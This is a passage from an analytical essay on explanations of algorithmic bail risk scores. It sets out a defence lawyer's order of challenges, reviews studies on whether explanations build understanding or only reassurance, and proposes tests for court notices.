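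Both papers also treat the software's output as the decision. When a judge makes the final decision, as Huang and Grote acknowledge, a person may need to contest how the judge used the score, even if the score itself is sound. If R. gets the label removed, the judge still has to decide again without it and may have other reasons for detention.

### The order in which a defence lawyer would try the grounds

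A lawyer with ten minutes before a bail hearing should start with whatever is cheap to check and would settle the most.

1. Read the entries to R. and ask whether each one is true. If the missed date is someone else's, the court's own records can prove it and the label goes.
2. If the date is R.'s, ask what happened that day. A hospital letter may take an hour to get. R. can't use this argument together with the first one, so the lawyer has to know the answer before saying anything to the judge.
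3. Argue that the score doesn't answer the legal question. This needs no documents beyond a description of what the tool predicts, and it works even if the label is correct. It is also the best reply to a judge who treats 63 percent as the chance of violence.
4. Check for factors that the law forbids or that the court would struggle to defend, by reading the weights or, for a black box, by running queries. R.'s age is the obvious candidate. The judge may not want to rule on it at a first appearance, so the lawyer should at least get the objection on the record.
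5. Ask for a set of equally accurate models, drawn at random by someone independent. This takes an expert and access to the county's old cases, and is more realistic for a public defender's office that is challenging the tool on behalf of many clients.
6. Use a strange result from LIME or a counterfactual to ask for more disclosure or an expert. If a job appeared to raise R.'s risk, for example, that would be a good reason to examine the model, but a weak reason to release R. that morning.

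## Testing whether people understand explanations and use them to contest

A clear notice and a list of grounds help R. only if R. or the lawyer can use them, and there is little direct evidence on whether they can. Researchers have mostly asked members of the public to imagine a decision and rate how fair it seems, so more is known about whether explanations reassure people than about whether they help anyone find a mistake.

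### Explanations raised trust and reduced the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

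| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are big changes, considering that everyone had lost. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so even people who got an explanation trusted the process only moderately and still leaned towards appealing. The ruling was also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake. Someone facing jail might appeal whatever the notice said, or might be too exhausted to try.

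People's feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. That is a good reason for courts to explain their decisions, but people can feel respected without understanding the decision. A courteous paragraph that gave R. nothing to check might have much the same effect on trust.

### Even an empty reason made decisions seem fairer

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusals: an asylum seeker couldn't move nearer to his sister, a mother couldn't have a bilingual daycare place, and a student couldn't join a master's course. Some participants saw no reasons. Others saw a "placebo" reason, a sentence saying only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. The rest saw the general criteria, either alone or with a reason specific to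 the applicant. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

On a seven-point scale, the placebo, a sentence that gave no real reason, raised fairness ratings by 0.39 points when a human had decided and by 0.30 when a machine had. Stating the specific cause of the refusal raised them by 0.82 and 1.22 points respectively. The placebo therefore had nearly half the effect of a real reason for human decisions, and about a quarter for automated ones. When a human refused someone a university place, the specific reasons did no better than the placebo.

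People did respond to content overall. Specific reasons reduced the gap between human and automated decisions from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. But R.'s poor notice, with its line about having "had regard to all the circumstances", is a placebo too, and a court that judged its notices by fairness ratings might conclude that this one worked.

These were administrative decisions about other people. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, which are closer to R.'s case. The 7,651 participants evaluated decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm. Like the German study, this research is about how fair a procedure seems, and a procedure could seem fair even if R.'s file contained someone else's missed court date.

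### Understanding or reassurance?

A fall in appeals isn't bad in itself. Hopeless appeals take up defendants' time and raise false hopes, and a good explanation might persuade someone with no grounds to drop the idea. The trouble is that a merely soothing explanation would also reduce appeals. The percentages in this table are invented, and show how many people would appeal:

| What people receive | Decision is sound | Decision rests on a mistake | Average if 1 decision in 10 rests on a mistake |
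|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| An explanation that informs | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| An explanation that only reassures | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 60 to 45 percent. The informative one does it by helping people tell good decisions from bad ones, so people with a valid complaint become more likely to appeal. The reassuring one makes those same people less likely to appeal than if they had received no explanation. A study that reports only the overall appeal rate can't distinguish the two explanations.

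To test whether an explanation helps people understand a decision, researchers must explain some decisions they know to be wrong. They could give each participant a short history ("you were at work on 12 March, and nobody had told you about a hearing"), then a notice that either fits the history or contradicts it. If the explanation helps people understand, those whose notice contradicts their history should be more inclined to appeal than those whose notice fits it. Including a placebo notice would show how much of any fall in appeals comes from getting a reason of any kind.

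### What people want to know and contest

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan. Versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

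Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and a chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The employee's check had no detectable effect, but this may not hold for bail, where a judge decides every case. The group without an explanation still saw which facts the bank had asked for, so the comparison is similar to one between what Loomis got, a list of his answers, and what he wanted, an explanation of how those answers counted.

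People felt that Kim had little say, even with a right to contest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express views at −1.84 with no way to contest, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if a new human reviewer would decide again. Nobody had to write an objection for Kim, so the study can't show whether the explanation would have improved one.

Yurrita and colleagues had first asked 58 other people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors or their weights, and ten objected to any use of AI. The most popular explanation showed how each factor influenced the result and what changes would have altered it. R.'s better notice and the published weights together provide roughly the same information. Of the 134 people in the main study who saw an explanation, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system,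 while 23 worried that extra information would make things harder to follow.

The style of explanation may matter less than its designers hope. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues tested four styles of explanation for decisions about things like loans, promotions and car insurance. The explanations listed each factor's influence, gave the changes that would alter the result, described a similar past customer, or gave statistics about people of the same age, sex and so on. Nineteen people thought aloud in a laboratory, 325 answered online in groups that each saw one style or no explanation, and 65 compared all four styles. Style affected fairness ratings mainly when people could compare several. R. will get only one notice, so the online groups are the better guide for a court.

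Binns and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether an explanation conveyed the model's real logic. They asked people whether they agreed that they understood the process, but someone can agree and still be completely wrong about it. A comment from one laboratory participant is more revealing. The participant objected that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean the next one would do badly, because something else might have caused it. A better description of the score wouldn't answer this, because the participant was objecting to judging one person by others.

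*Information That Matters* (2024) described two AI systems, one for predicting employment and one for monitoring health, to people with little knowledge of AI and answered whatever they asked. The resulting catalogue covers the data, the system's technical details, how people use it and the context around it. Their questions depended partly on the risks and benefits they already expected. Defendants probably expect different risks than jobseekers do, so a court would do better to interview some defendants than to rely on this catalogue.

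### Explanations can make a wrong output more convincing

Judges also need to catch mistakes. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made mistakes harder to catch, rather than helping by showing people where to look. In the experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for an office job, using each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as grades and English skills, had affected each estimate.

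The charts for the bad estimates were wrong in the same direction. One showed an applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade. Anyone who compared the two could have spotted the problem.

Participants did notice problems with the bad estimates. Their own ratings differed from the bad estimates by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the bad estimates than people who didn't. They also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58. Hunsicker and colleagues think that an explanation may persuade people whatever it contains.

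The result comes from an exploratory analysis of one kind of chart, and only about 40 percent of the participants had ever selected job applicants. Other studies have found that explanations help people recognise errors. Still, the result is a warning for courts, because a judge who sees a chart in which R.'s missed court date adds 13 points may take it as confirmation that R. missed court. The screen should show the attendance record next to the chart, and a judge who had noted a provisional decision before seeing the score could at least compare the two.

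### How judges use scores, or ignore them

Judges don't always follow a risk score. *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020) quotes a 2018 report on Kentucky, where the default for defendants with a low or moderate score was release without money bail. The median judge granted this to only 37 percent of those defendants. That figure doesn't show whether the judges understood the scores. They may have known about a threat that the tool left out, distrusted the tool, or thought "moderate" meant a higher risk than it did.

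People may misread the levels of a risk scale, for example by assuming that the top level of five means a risk of 81 to 100 percent. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4* describes a study of one pretrial tool in which only 35 percent of the people at the top level missed court or were rearrested before trial. When missed court and rearrest were counted separately, both rates were low enough at every level to match what a reader would expect of the bottom level. A court could test its judges in a minute by asking them to write down what percentage they think each level means.

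Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used their sentencing tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials, who called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, part of the reason was that the state's sentencing commission, after years of public criticism, had stopped the tool from showing judges the risk scores. The tool only prompted them to order more information, usually a background report, on low- and high-risk defendants. Judges already had habits about when to order reports, and none of those interviewed wanted to change them.

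Their indifference is therefore weak evidence about how judges respond to a score they can see, as the judge who sentenced Loomis could. Researchers can use interviews to learn why people say they ignore a tool, but to measure how a score changes decisions, they need to compare similar cases with and without it, preferably choosing at random which cases get the score.

### A sentencing predictor that public defenders barely used

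In Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), Megan Stevenson and a colleague sought a partner office to test software meant to help the defence. The software estimated the range of likely outcomes for a client from facts such as the offence and criminal history. A lawyer could use it to judge whether a plea offer was good, or to show a sceptical client that it was. The researchers proposed to choose at random which defenders got the tool first and which of them showed the estimates to clients.

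In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), including Stevenson, report the resulting field experiment. Public defenders had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, but used it so little that nobody could measure its effect on sentences. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the low use, because in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did.

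Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted the benefits would be worth it. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even where its estimates were better than their intuition. The design also raised difficult ethical questions that reduced trust.

The experiment can't show whether the tool would have helped clients, but it does show that stated interest is a poor predictor of use. People who say they want an explanation may likewise never open it. The defenders' distrust was partly reasonable, because a lawyer who knows about R.'s hospital stay should take it into account. But knowing one extra fact doesn't make the lawyer's overall estimate more accurate than the software's.

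Heavy workloads probably also limit the use of explanations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, interviewed 17 defenders and found that a common barrier to using AI was the risk of hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. A lawyer who has to check every line of an explanation may reasonably decide to spend the time on a witness instead.

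### A simple test of an explanation

A court can test a notice before adopting it by giving readers three tasks. With R.'s better notice, they might look like this:

| Task | Example | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a changed case | "Suppose R. had a job and one fewer arrest. Would the label stay?" (No, 43 percent.) "A job and one more arrest?" (Yes, 60 percent.) | More correct answers than from readers with no explanation |
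| Find a planted error | The notice lists a missed hearing on 12 March, but the court's records show that it was someone else's | Readers report the error when it is there, and rarely when it isn't |
| Name a ground of challenge | "What would you ask the judge to look at again, and why?" | A fact or rule that could change the label or the order |

The notice must not contain the answers to the prediction questions, or the questions will test only memory. R.'s notice says that a job would have lowered the score to 51 percent. A reader who also understands that arrests raise the score can work out both answers without knowing the weights. There should be at least four questions, and the answer to half of them should be "yes". Someone guessing would get all four right only about 6 percent of the time. Even answering every question correctly doesn't prove that someone understands the explanation,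 because people can learn to predict a label without knowing its causes.

Some readers should get a file with no errors. Suppose 70 percent of the people given one notice report a mistake when there is one, but 60 percent also report one when there isn't. That notice has mainly made them suspicious. A notice with figures of 55 and 10 percent is much more useful, although fewer of its readers caught the error. The test should also include mistakes in the explanation itself, such as a sentence that wrongly attributes the label to R.'s lack of a job, which a careful reader could catch from the figures in the notice.

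Two defence lawyers should mark the answers about grounds without knowing which notice each reader saw. "This is unfair" would get no marks. "I didn't have a job because I was ill" might be true and worth telling the judge, but it wouldn't remove the label. "That hearing wasn't mine" would get full marks if the file supported it, because a wrong entry that changes the result is one kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider sufficient.

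Readers should also rate how well they think they understood. If a notice raises those ratings but doesn't improve performance on the tasks, it is only reassuring people. Researchers should compare each notice with a placebo notice and with no explanation. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent in the share of readers who find the error, they need about 170 readers per notice who receive a file containing it. Judges and defence lawyers should do the same tasks with a ten-minute limit, since that may be all the time they have in practice.

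### Testing with real defendants

Testing a notice on volunteers can show that it is confusing, but volunteers can't fully stand in for R. R. would know at once that the missed hearing was someone else's, while volunteers have to learn this from a made-up history. They are also calm and not facing detention. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in the UK justice system and found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations looked at the staff who operated the tools, and relied on what those staff reported about time saved and satisfaction.

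Researchers shouldn't plant errors in real files, but real files already contain some. A county could introduce the better notice in a few randomly chosen courtrooms while the others kept the old one for a few months. Auditors would then check a random sample of files from both groups against the original records. The main result would be the share of mistakes that someone had corrected before the judge decided. Counting appeals would be easier, but it would again be hard to tell whether the notice had helped people understand or only reassured them. The study would have to be large, because if 2 percent of files had a wrong court date, the files of 1,000 defendants would contain only 20 such mistakes.

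The county should also record how far each challenge got. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes contesting a decision as a series of stages, where failure at any stage blocks the rest. Someone who fully understands a decision still needs access to evidence, somebody to hear the challenge, clear standards and an effective remedy. If most defendants notice the wrong date but can't get the attendance records before the hearing, the county should give their lawyers direct access to the records, because rewriting the notice again won't help them.
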